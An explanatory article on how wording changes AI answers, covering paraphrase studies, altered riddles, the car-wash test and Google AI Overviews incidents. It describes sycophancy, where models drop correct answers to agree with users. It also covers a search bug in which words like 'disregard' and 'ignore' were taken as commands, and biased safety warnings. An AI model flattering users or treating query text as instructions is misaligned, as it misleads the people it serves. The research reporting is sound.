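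The team then had an automated system rewrite prompts using technical terms and explicit instructions. For coding tasks, this reduced the standard deviation of Grok's scores from 12.96 to 7.73 and raised the average from 77 to 83. For health questions, it halved the standard deviation but lowered the average slightly, from 83.5 to 81.5. The rewrites often narrowed the request. In one example, a request for a function to sort a list became a request for QuickSort, a particular sorting method. Users can get steadier answers this way only if they know the technical term for what they want.

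Alkaeed tested five language models on medical exam questions: GPT-3.5, Llama 3, a medical version of Llama 3, and two older medical models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT. The study compared the original questions with versions that replaced medical terms with synonyms and versions that changed the sentence structure, using 100 questions from a collection called MedMCQA in each condition. GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell from 99.2 per cent with the original questions to 96.1 per cent with synonyms and 94.2 per cent with restructured sentences. The rates for the other four models fell similarly.

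It is unclear how many of those losses were wrong diagnoses. Alkaeed defines the rate as the share of valid responses, but counts a wrong diagnosis as a failure in one example and describes a fall of about this size as a loss of accuracy in the conclusion. The rewording also did not always preserve the meaning. One suggested synonym for "auscultation", which means listening to the sounds of the body, is "stethoscope". Alkaeed warns in the abstract that rewording can change clinical advice, and in one example the diagnosis changes from chronic lung disease to fluid in the lungs. But the study gives no reliable rate for such errors, and its models are not the ones behind today's assistants.

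The way a patient writes can affect a doctor's answer as well as a model's. An anxious or rambling message may hide a symptom that a plain one makes obvious, so a changed answer is not always the model's fault. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) describes a test that allows for this. The researchers varied the gender, style and format of patient descriptions, and asked both people and models whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician or needed further resources. Testers can use the human answers to judge whether a model reacts unusually strongly to the same change.

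### A recheck on current models

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the clearest recent test of paraphrasing, although paraphrasing is not its main subject. The researchers asked models what to deal with first when a person or animal is in little danger but an object is about to be damaged. In one question, a healthy dog is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in beside it. The models often chose the dog, while four human raters always chose the object.

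To check that these results did not depend on the exact phrasing, the team had Gemini 3.8 Flash reword all 285 questions. Two other models compared each new version with the original, and the team dropped any version in which either model found a change of meaning or another fault, which left 262. The team read 50 of these and found no changes of meaning. They then put each reworded question to four models four times and compared the results with earlier answers to the original wording. The table gives the share of answers that put the person or animal first.

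| Model | Original wording | New wording | Change in points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 | −22.3 to +9.8 |

The last column shows the range of changes reasonably compatible with the data. All four ranges include zero, so the team found no reliable effect of rewording. For DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, the data make an average shift of more than about ten points unlikely. The range for Jev, which picks between set options instead of writing an answer, is too wide to rule out a large effect.

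However, these overall rates would stay the same if equal numbers of questions flipped towards the animal and towards the object. Choices also varied substantially without any rewording. In the main experiment, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi each made both choices on more than a third of the questions when asked four times in identical wording.

Li and colleagues caution that their check covers only careful rewrites of one type of question. They used 2026 models through an API, with a one-line system prompt, no search and the lowest available reasoning settings. None of the experiments described so far tested a deployed assistant, so the effect in ChatGPT or Gemini could be larger or smaller.

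### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Some of the measured sensitivity may come from the tests. If a scoring program accepts only the letter B, it will reject "The second option is correct". Suppose a model chooses the right option for 80 of 100 questions under each of two wordings, but one wording leads it to write 20 of those answers as full sentences. The program will report scores of 80 and 60, although the model made the same choices both times. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) addresses the dispute over whether prompt sensitivity is a weakness of the models or a product of how researchers evaluate them.

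Several of the experiments are open to this objection. Liu and Chu measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with the correct letter, but only three of their twelve templates included an instruction to reply with A, B, C or D. A model is more likely to begin with a letter when the prompt includes that instruction, however well it can answer the question. This may help explain their finding that, in most of the models, the template affected the next token's score more than the question did. In one of Alkaeed's examples, the diagnosis stayed correct after rewording, but the model mislabeled the parts of its answer and so failed a formatting check.

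Scoring can't explain every changed answer. An added space switched GPT-3.5's answer from "sarcastic" to "not sarcastic", which changed the meaning, not just the wording. Salinas and Morstatter also tried to read badly formatted replies instead of rejecting them automatically. Asking for the answer in XML, a data format, still reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy to 74.4 per cent, from 79.6 per cent when they specified no format.

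An AI judge, a second model that reads and scores the answers, can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar words, but it can also misjudge how much two answers differ. Grok's instructions in the study by Xie and colleagues show how a judge can exaggerate small differences. A lenient judge could instead treat two medical answers as equivalent even though one leaves out a warning. Li and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having their judges identify only which action came first. They found little change, but they also used newer models than most of the earlier studies, so it is unclear whether better scoring or better models explain the result.

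The most direct way to tell whether a gap between wordings comes from the rigid scoring program or from the model is to score the same answers twice, once with the program and once with people who don't know which wording produced each answer. Any gap that disappears in the second scoring came from the program, and any that remains after allowing for variation between repeated runs comes from the model.

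### When the wording carries an opinion

"I'm sure antibiotics cure colds" is not a paraphrase of "Do antibiotics cure colds?" because it adds the user's belief. But the medical facts are the same, so the assistant should reject the claim in both cases. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users, even when this makes its answer less sound, *sycophancy*.

Bhalla and Gligorić's *SWAY* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, cites controlled experiments from the same year in which sycophancy was substantially higher when the user did not ask a question, and higher still when the claim was in the first person. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a similar result from Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that a user's opinion could override a model's otherwise correct answer, whether or not the user claimed to be an expert, and that first-person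 claims had more influence than third-person ones. "I think the answer is X" should therefore be more likely to produce a sycophantic answer than "Some people think the answer is X".

The opinion probably affects the answer more than the missing question mark does. Salinas and Morstatter's commands were not questions either, and they hardly affected GPT-3.5's accuracy. But the two researchers tested an older model on different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

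Models also differ in how the source and tone of an opinion in the prompt affect their answers. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became less accurate when the prompt included someone else's opinion in assertive language. Claude 3.5 Haiku was sensitive to both the tone of the opinion and the expertise of its source. Llama 3 8B was less affected by an assertive tone but strongly influenced by experts' opinions. The paper advises people who use GPT-4o to hedge their language. These models date from 2024, so their successors may not differ in the same ways.

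Li and colleagues tested how much an added judgement can change newer models' answers. They stopped four models partway through their reasoning about the person or animal and the object, and inserted one of three sentences of equal length. Compared with a neutral sentence, one that gave living things priority over property raised the share of answers favouring the person or animal by 19 to 38 percentage points. A reminder of the physical facts moved answers towards the object by only about 1 to 5 points. Because the sentences were inserted into the model's own reasoning rather than a user's message, the results don't measure sycophancy. They show that adding a value judgement can have a much larger effect than the paraphrases in the same study, although the two experiments used different models.

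Many studies measure sycophancy by the *flip rate*, the share of answers that change after the user expresses an opinion. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* points out that a single flip rate may not show whether the answers got better or worse. If 15 answers out of 100 change, the user may have led the model to abandon 15 correct answers or to fix 15 mistakes. A model that never changed its answer would have a perfect flip rate of zero, but it would keep its mistakes even when users corrected them.

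A fair test therefore needs at least three versions of each question: a neutral one, one where the user states the correct answer, and one where the user confidently states a wrong answer. For the question about colds, the neutral version shows how often the assistant gets the facts right on its own. If it usually answers that version correctly and agrees with "I'm sure antibiotics don't cure colds", but also often agrees with "I'm sure antibiotics cure colds", the problem is sycophancy rather than a lack of knowledge.

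## Familiar questions with one detail changed

Paraphrases test whether an assistant keeps its answer when the meaning stays the same. An assistant can also make the opposite mistake by answering the version of a question it has seen many times, even though a small change has made a different answer correct.

The best-known example is a riddle in which a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is the boy's mother, which people miss if they assume that surgeons are men.

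The prompt engineer Riley Goodside wrote a version that begins with "The emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" and asks how this man can call the boy his son. The question already contains the answer. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) reports trying it on Claude Sonnet 4 through both the app and the API. Each time, the model answered that the boy must have two fathers.

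That is not the stock answer, so the changed detail had some effect. But a second father is needed only to resolve a contradiction in the original riddle, where the first has died in a crash. Goodside's question mentions neither a crash nor another man.

Anthropic had already tried to prevent this. In the system prompt for Claude 3.7, it told the model to quote every premise of a "classic puzzle" before answering, to check whether the puzzle was a new variant. Anthropic removed the instruction for Claude 4. When Willison put it back, Sonnet 4 still needed several more hints before it gave the right answer.

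The same thing can happen with more serious questions. In July 2025, Mount Sinai announced a study in which researchers at its New York medical school and their collaborators tested AI models on altered medical ethics cases. According to press coverage quoted by Mind Matters (2025), one case was a familiar dilemma in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. The researchers changed it so that the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding the refusal.

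### Why the familiar answer can win

The usual explanation is that the model's training text contained the original question many times, nearly always followed by the same answer. Changing one detail makes a new answer more probable, but the rest of the wording still favours the old one. In an invented example, the familiar wording puts the old answer's natural log probability 3 above the new answer's, and the changed detail reduces that gap to 1. The old answer is then still about 2.7 times as probable as the new one.

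If this is right, a model that remembers a riddle well should do worse on an altered version of it. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 internet riddles by making a small edit to each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible if Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed.

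Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each riddle ten times. They were right 84.9 per cent of the time on the genuine riddles and 50.7 per cent on the altered ones. All nine did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell the least. In 90.8 per cent of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the model treated the riddle as if it contained a trick.

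To measure memorisation, the team gave each model the first 40 per cent of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. When a model remembered a riddle better, its odds of solving it were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were only 0.76 times as high. The second factor would reduce a 50 per cent chance to about 43 per cent. This supports memorisation as an explanation, but the effect is too small to account for most of the failures. A riddle's style may also prompt a model to look for a trick, even if the model doesn't remember that riddle.

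A wrong answer to a riddle doesn't show whether the model had the knowledge to get it right. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) checks for this knowledge by asking models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and also asking for the length of each river. A model that puts one river at 900 km and another at 1,100 km but names the first as longer has contradicted its own figures.

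The team asked ten open models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, to compare pairs of rivers, cities, mountains and seven other kinds of thing. Ranking each pair by a model's own numbers would have given the right answer substantially more often than asking the model directly. Three surface features influenced the models' choices: the order of the two names, how well known each was, and how strongly each was associated with words such as "longest".

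These features often match the right answer. The tallest mountain, for example, is also famous. The researchers therefore selected comparisons so that each feature matched the right answer in exactly half of them, independently of the other features. Order had the largest effect. The smallest Qwen3 model was about twice as likely to be right when the correct name was in the position it tended to choose. Fame raised the chance of a correct answer by roughly 10 to 25 per cent, and word association by 5 to 15 per cent.

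The largest models relied on their own numbers more often, especially when those numbers were accurate. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that taking a shortcut may be rational when a model's numbers are unreliable. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points but did not remove the contradictions. In some cases the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. All ten models are much smaller than those behind the leading assistants, so the study is better evidence that the shortcuts exist than of how often ChatGPT or Gemini uses them.

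### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? You have to drive, because the car needs to be there. The four assistants in the original post all recommended walking. The question fits a familiar pattern, since people usually advise walking when the distance is short, but it isn't based on a famous riddle.

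Felix Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that when Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, asked 53 models the question once, 11 correctly chose driving. When Opper asked each model ten more times, only five chose driving every time and 33 never did. Perplexity's Sonar was right in the single test and wrong in all ten repeats. The reason given in its correct answer was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres, which had nothing to do with where the car was.

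A model can also choose driving just because it tends to recommend driving. To detect this, a tester needs a second question in which walking is the right answer, such as whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in two experiments in *The Model Says Walk*.

In the first, they varied the distance *d* from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated a score from the probabilities in seven open models:

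s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive).

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. If the need for the car settled the matter, the score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way as the score for a trip to a coffee shop, but from a lower level:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ,

where δ was between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. Six of the seven preferred walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving only at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. They would recommend driving to a car wash 5 kilometres away, but largely because it is far.

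The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance. It gave the right answer because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, at only +0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away. Adding its δ of −2.5 gives −1.6, or odds of about five to one for driving.

The second experiment used 100 pairs of everyday questions and ten models, most of them from leading vendors. The questions in each pair differed by a small edit that reversed the sensible choice. In one pair, the team replaced "couch" with "lamp", which is light enough to carry. The table shows how often some of the models chose the option the hidden requirement calls for, such as driving, first when the requirement applied and then when it didn't.

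| Model | Requirement applies | Requirement doesn't apply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

(The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.) Claude Opus 4.6 would get a perfect score on a test that used only the first column, but the second column shows that it also acted as if the requirement applied in 18 per cent of the cases where it didn't. Older tests such as GSM-NoOp, a set of maths problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper *GSM-Symbolic*, add irrelevant text to a problem that already contains everything needed to solve it, whereas here the model has to supply the decisive fact itself.

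### Whether newer models still fail

IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky says people can no longer reproduce the car wash result because the question has been on Reddit and models have "learned" it. Her colleague Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically smaller or have "thinking" switched off. Both comments appear in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*.

Knowing the viral question may not help a model with similar ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the versions of commercial models available in July 2026, with their default reasoning settings. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models correctly chose driving only 46 per cent of the time on average. Across all the questions in which something had to be brought along, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47 per cent of the time. The failure therefore persisted,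 although mostly in this type of question. When the hidden requirement was of another type, the ten models together were right at least 92 per cent of the time.

An assistant that searches the web may also find the test's answer online. In a later Opper poll with slightly different wording, Perplexity's Sonar Pro correctly chose to take the car and cited articles about the car wash test in its explanation.

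The more recent Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also failed often, on a harder set of questions. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests for plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that make each one look like a calculation problem. Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and refused to produce a plan 54.8 per cent of the time, the best result of the twelve models, compared with 45.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. These figures don't show how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers repeatedly revised the questions to make a model fail and kept the versions that did.

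Models often failed despite having the relevant knowledge. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, detected the problem but still complied with the request on 44 per cent of the questions. Models often gave the right answer when Wu and colleagues asked about the impossible premise without the surrounding task, which fits what Lehmann and colleagues found with rivers and mountains.

Step-by-step instructions can help with a single question. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times and got no correct answers. Telling the model to set out the situation, task, action and result raised its success rate to 85 per cent. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with the same instructions. But when the instructions were part of longer prompts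 like those companies use in their products, the model got only 6 of 20 right with one prompt and none of 20 with another. A fix that works in a short API test may therefore fail in a deployed assistant, and it may also fail on new wordings.

### Exam questions without the expected answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to medical exams. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard collection, and replaced the correct option (in one question, "Reassurance") with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, and kept the 68 questions where it was. The patient's case stayed the same, so a model that worked out the right treatment should have noticed that it was missing from the list.

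All six models did worse. Of the two reasoning models in the test, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers out of 68 to 57, and OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55 to 29, and the other three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) each gave 18 to 25 fewer correct answers.

Bedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models partly match familiar answer patterns instead of reasoning about the patient. But the edit may also have made the questions harder. Someone who half remembers a treatment can recognise it in a list, whereas choosing "None of the other answers" requires enough confidence to reject every other option. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fall comes from this added difficulty. Vendors have replaced all six models since the tests in March and April 2025, so the size of the fall probably doesn't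 apply to current assistants.

### Ambiguous puzzles and human mistakes

Some altered puzzles have more than one reasonable answer. A boy can have two fathers, so Sonnet 4 would have been right to mention that possibility, but it was wrong to say that this boy must have two. SlashGear's *4 Simple Questions ChatGPT Still Can't Answer* describes a version of the riddle about two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. This version reveals which guard is which, so you could ask the honest one for the safe door. ChatGPT instead gave the question that solves the original riddle, which still works but is more complicated than necessary.

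"How is this possible?" also implies that something needs explaining, so it is reasonable to look for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues found that some of their altered riddles had a valid inventive answer, and they counted these answers as correct in their main results. The models still did much worse on the altered riddles.

Some people similarly objected that the car wash question gives too little information. To guard against this, Li, Zhang and colleagues kept only questions on which at least four of five human raters agreed about the right choice. Their results also show that an automatic grader can make the same mistake as the model it grades. When they told GPT-5.4 about the hidden requirement and asked it to grade answers to questions where the requirement no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

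People get some of these questions wrong too. A polling company put the car wash question to 10,000 people for Opper, and only 71.5 per cent chose driving. Seven of the 53 models did better. The two figures measure different things, though, because each model answered ten times and each person only once. The poll shows how many people made the mistake, but not whether the same people would make it again. People may also pay less attention in a quick two-button poll than when they are about to wash a car.

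On riddles, people and models tend to make opposite mistakes. The 100 people whom Fascendini and colleagues tested at Princeton University solved 50.5 per cent of the genuine riddles and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones. They were more likely to overlook a real trick than to see one that wasn't there. This comparison favours people on the altered riddles. The models often had a memorised answer to override, but the participants did not, because the researchers excluded answers from anyone who already knew the riddle. A fairer test would be to teach people the original riddles and give them the altered versions later. The models were also at a disadvantage because none of them used extended reasoning, which many assistants now offer.

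## How wording steers search-based answers

Most of the experiments so far gave a model a fixed input and changed only the question. In a product that searches the web, wording also affects what happens before the model writes anything: whether an AI-written answer appears, which pages the model receives, and whether the system treats the text as a search or as a message to a chatbot.

### Whether an overview appears

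*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), the Washington University audit, reports the best available figures on what triggers Google's AI Overviews. Each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, the audit's program collected the searches trending in the United States in 19 subject categories. It then entered each one into Google from a server in Virginia, using a new browser profile every time so that earlier searches couldn't affect the results.

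Of the 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7 per cent) produced an AI Overview. The rate was 64.7 per cent for questions and 9.5 per cent for everything else. Questions made up 8 per cent of all searches but more than a third of those with an overview. The rate also varied with the type of question and the length of the search.

| Form of the search | Number of searches | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|
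| Begins with "how" | 535 | 84.3% |
| Begins with "why" | 139 | 73.4% |
| Begins with "who" | 353 | 47.9% |
| Begins with "did" | 211 | 39.8% |
| Not a question, one word | 5,941 | 9.9% |
| Not a question, two words | 22,939 | 3.4% |
| Not a question, five words | 2,139 | 18.5% |
| Not a question, six or more words | 1,125 | 38.7% |

The searches by the two parents in the first section would fall into different rows. "How much children's paracetamol can I give my four-year-old?" begins with "how", while "paracetamol syrup dose 16 kg" is a five-word search that isn't a question. If overviews appeared as often for searches about medicines as for the trending ones, the first parent would get an overview 84 per cent of the time and the second less than 19 per cent. The real figures could be quite different, because sport accounted for 51 per cent of the sample and health for only 0.5 per cent.

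Xu and colleagues compared different searches, not two wordings of the same search, so they didn't measure the effect of rewording alone. Questions may get more overviews partly because people tend to ask them about subjects that get more overviews anyway. But subject category can't explain the whole gap, because 64.7 per cent of questions got overviews, compared with 46.1 per cent of searches in the highest category, hobbies and leisure. The question form, or some finer difference in subject, must account for the rest.

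The gap may also be larger than it looks, because a search counted as a question only if it began with one of fifteen words, such as "how", "is" or "can". "Should" isn't one of them, so "should I see a doctor" wouldn't count as a question.

Xu and colleagues suspect that Google makes undisclosed editorial choices about which subjects get overviews. The low overview rates for politics (7.5 per cent) and for law and government (9.6 per cent) fit the company's stated caution on sensitive topics. But the rate was also low for sport (9.8 per cent) and much higher for health (26.6 per cent), which is surely a sensitive topic. A low rate may just mean that people searched for names instead of asking questions.

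*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reported a much higher rate for Google, which produced overviews for 97.0 per cent of 499 English queries and 97.6 per cent of 499 Chinese ones. The two studies most likely differ so much because they used different queries, so 13.7 per cent is not a general rate for Google. The language of a search can also affect whether an AI answer appears. The Chinese search engine Baidu produced overviews for 82.0 per cent of the Chinese queries but only 4.0 per cent of the English ones.

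### Which pages the model receives

Xu and colleagues found that 29.8 per cent of the websites cited in Google's overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same search. They conclude that Google selects sources for overviews separately from its normal ranking. Query fan-out may explain part of this. If the system also runs several related searches, it can cite pages that rank well for those but not for the user's own words. Rewording a question can then change the sources by changing both the related searches and the results of the original one.

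Some wordings lead to a *data void*, a subject with few reliable pages. Google gave this explanation for its 2024 AI overview about eating rocks. Practically nobody had searched for that question before screenshots of the answer spread. Google pointed out that the overview linked faithfully to its source, which was satirical.

A data void can affect one phrasing of a question and not another. "Is it dangerous to swallow stones?" would probably bring up medical pages, because doctors have reason to write about that. "How many rocks should I eat?" assumes that some number is right, and hardly any serious health writer would assume that. Other questions with a false premise carry the same risk, since the pages that best match the wording may be those that accept the premise.

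In the same post, Google gave three reasons why overviews usually go wrong: the system misinterprets the query, it misinterprets the language on a web page, or there isn't much good information. Google contrasted these problems with the invented answers of other AI products. However, Xu and colleagues found that about 11 per cent of the checkable claims in overviews lacked support in the cited pages or conflicted with them. Google's explanations of two incidents in 2026 fit the three reasons fairly well, but its explanation of a third, in August, leaves the cause less clear.

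### May: single words taken as commands

On 22 May 2026, a user on X pointed out that Google was treating a search for "disregard" as an instruction. Journalists repeated the search and got different replies. Android Authority got a reply saying it would ignore the previous prompt and start fresh. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google [Updated]* (2026) quotes "Understood. Message disregarded", and Tom's Guide's *Don't search 'disregard'* quotes a reply that begins "No problem at all".

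Other words had the same effect, including "remember", "forget", "start" and "finished". Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) adds that the usual definition box had disappeared for the three words in its title. The fault was inconsistent. The Tom's Guide writer never saw it on a desktop computer, and on a phone "disregard" triggered it but "ignore" and "dismiss" did not.

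Google had announced an AI-based redesign of its search box three days earlier, and some reports linked the bug to it. A spokesperson told MacRumors that the bug was unrelated to the redesign and was a problem with AI Overviews. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, later confirmed that the immediate cause was the system treating "ignore" as a command instead of a word to look up, according to MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026).

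Reid explained what the mistake was but not which part of the system made it. One plausible guess is that the model mistook the query for an instruction, since it receives its instructions, the retrieved pages and the query as one sequence of tokens. "How long do I boil an egg?" is clearly a question to answer, but "disregard" on its own could pass for another instruction. Android Authority found that adding "definition" to the search didn't help. A person would recognize "disregard definition" as a dictionary search, but it can also be read as a command to disregard a definition.

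The trigger could have prevented the problem by leaving these words to the ordinary dictionary box. There is no sign that the model dropped its instructions. It wrote that it would, which is a likely reply when someone types "disregard".

Google's first visible change was narrow. A news report reproduced in techyes' *Google ai overviews search disregard* (2026) describes chatbot replies to "ignore" and "skip" on the afternoon of 22 May. An update from the same day says Google had stopped showing an overview for "disregard". One guess is that Google was withholding overviews for individual words while it worked on a broader fix.

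In mid-June, Mehta wrote that the promised fix had not arrived. He had reproduced the flirtatious reply to "you mean a lot to me" and got similar replies to other affectionate phrases, along with some ordinary explanations of what a phrase meant. When he typed the same words into Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, all three were less affectionate than the search engine. Google's own chatbot, Gemini, handled the phrase better than Google's search feature did, perhaps because Gemini has training or instructions for personal messages that the search feature lacks.

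### July: a white doctor or a black doctor

In late July, many people compared the searches "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and "is it ok to only want a black doctor?". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) confirms that the answers differed in style. Its writer ran the searches on 29 July while signed out and in a private browser window, so personal history is an unlikely cause. Katie Miller, a podcaster and former press secretary to the US vice president, called the response "peak woke".

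Google replied on X that the response seemed to be "picking up particular web pages for this specific search", but did not name the pages. It said that this did not happen for all queries and that the Gemini app did not give the same response. It added that its teams were looking into the matter and would work to improve it.

Retrieval is a plausible cause. The two questions are worded almost identically, but people tend to write about them in different contexts. Pages about patients who want a black doctor may discuss trust and shared experience, while pages about patients who insist on a white one may discuss discrimination against hospital staff. A model that summarised each set accurately would give two very different answers. Retrieval could also explain why the Gemini app answered differently, since the app may have used other pages or not searched.

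However, none of this has been shown, and the phrase "particular web pages" leaves out Google's role. Google's systems chose the pages, and its model determined what the answer took from them. A tester could separate these two effects by giving the model the same pages with each version of the question. If the answers still differed, the pages couldn't be the whole explanation. Outsiders can run this test on a model through an API, but only Google can run it on the system behind its search page.

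Whether the two answers should match is also debatable. Someone who thinks any racial preference is wrong will expect identical answers, but someone who thinks a patient's reasons and history matter may not. The swap shows that Google treated the two questions differently, but calling either answer wrong requires a standard for a good answer.

### August: warnings about being alone with someone

The August case began when a Reddit user noticed that searches about being alone with people of different nationalities got very different overviews. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, confirmed this for the news site Futurism on 20 August. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the overview advised them to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. It also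 included a caveat that being alone with another person is a concern only if you feel threatened or uncomfortable.

Other people tried their own versions. Mitra tested religions, and Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* describes screenshots comparing a Muslim with an Israeli. NDTV reports on tests by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Euronews (2026) reports on a video that the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted on 23 August.

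| Tester | Alone with, warning given | Alone with, no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Futurism | An African, an Indian | A Briton |
| Bhaskar Mitra | A Muslim | A Christian, a Hindu |
| Screenshots on social media | A Muslim | An Israeli |
| Deutsche Welle | An Indian, Colombian or South African man (sometimes) | A German or British man |
| Alicia C'est Tout | An Algerian | An Italian |

For the Briton, the overview suggested making a cup of tea. Deutsche Welle also swapped "man" for "woman" and generally got more casual replies, often with tips on starting a conversation.

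In a reply on X on 20 August, Google agreed that the results "aren't what they should be" and said it was working on improvements. It added that results could vary a lot from search to search and that the warnings weren't unique to any one group. According to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026), a short summary of Futurism's reporting, Google told Futurism that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag.

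A flag of this kind is reasonable in principle. A person who types "I'm alone with" and a description into a search box may be frightened, and an unnecessary emergency number does less harm than a missing one. But every search in the table mentions being alone, so although that wording can explain why a warning appeared, it can't explain why one appeared for an African and not for a Briton. That difference must come from either the name of the group or chance.

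Google's explanation and its critics' could both be right. Google has not described how its flag works, but suppose that a classifier gives each search a danger score and the system adds a warning at 0.50 or above. In this invented example, "I'm alone with" contributes 0.47, "a Brit" 0.01 and "an African" 0.04. The totals are 0.48 and 0.51, so only the search about an African gets a warning. Nearly all of the score comes from the words the searches share, but the name of the group determines whether the warning appears.

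Mitra gives more weight to chance. He notes that other people reported similar warnings for religions and identities that had seemed safe in his test. He thinks Google may be sampling from the model's possible answers instead of always showing the most likely one, on top of the usual variation by place, time and user.

Bias learned in training is another possible cause. The French technology site Next put similar prompts to the Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Claude. According to the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular's *La IA de Google quedó bajo la lupa*, all three responded more favourably to some Western nationalities than to several African ones, though to different degrees. ChatGPT and Claude don't use Google's safety flag, so the flag can't explain their replies. The web pages that models learn from, and that search products retrieve, may contain the same stereotypes, so it is hard to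 tell whether the bias comes from the model or its sources.

Google's results changed within days. Shopifreaks writes that results for searches about nationalities became neutral after Futurism contacted the company, but that a search about someone from Virginia Beach, a US city, still brought up the warning. This fits Google's claim that the warnings weren't unique to any one group. It also suggests that the first patch covered nationalities but didn't fix the underlying reaction to the word "alone". If the French comedian ran her searches on the day she posted them, the patch had not yet reached her wording or her country either. Diario Popular reports that HuffPost had repeated the searches by 26 August and no longer necessarily got the earlier answers. Some replies were generic, and others were requests for more context.

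### Why the incidents give no failure rate

These cases show that particular searches produced bad answers for several people. They don't show how often, because nobody published how many searches people tried to get the screenshots. Suppose the August warning appeared at random in half of all searches, whichever group the user named. A person who searched once for each of three African and three European nationalities would have a (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, chance of getting warnings for all the African ones and none of the European ones. If 1,000 people tried this, about 16 would get screenshots that looked like clear proof of bias, and people share screenshots like those.

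Pure chance is still unlikely to explain everything in the table. Several testers found differences in much the same direction, and chance alone would also have produced many warnings about Europeans. But there were exceptions, such as a search about a Haitian that Diario Popular says got a neutral reply. The testers also used different phrases and languages, so you can't simply add their results together.

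Some screenshots may be fake. Google said in 2024 that many of those in circulation were, including ones about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars, and it encouraged people to run the searches themselves. Reproducing an answer is good evidence that it was real, but failing to reproduce it is weak evidence of a fake, because the answer may vary or Google may have changed it since.

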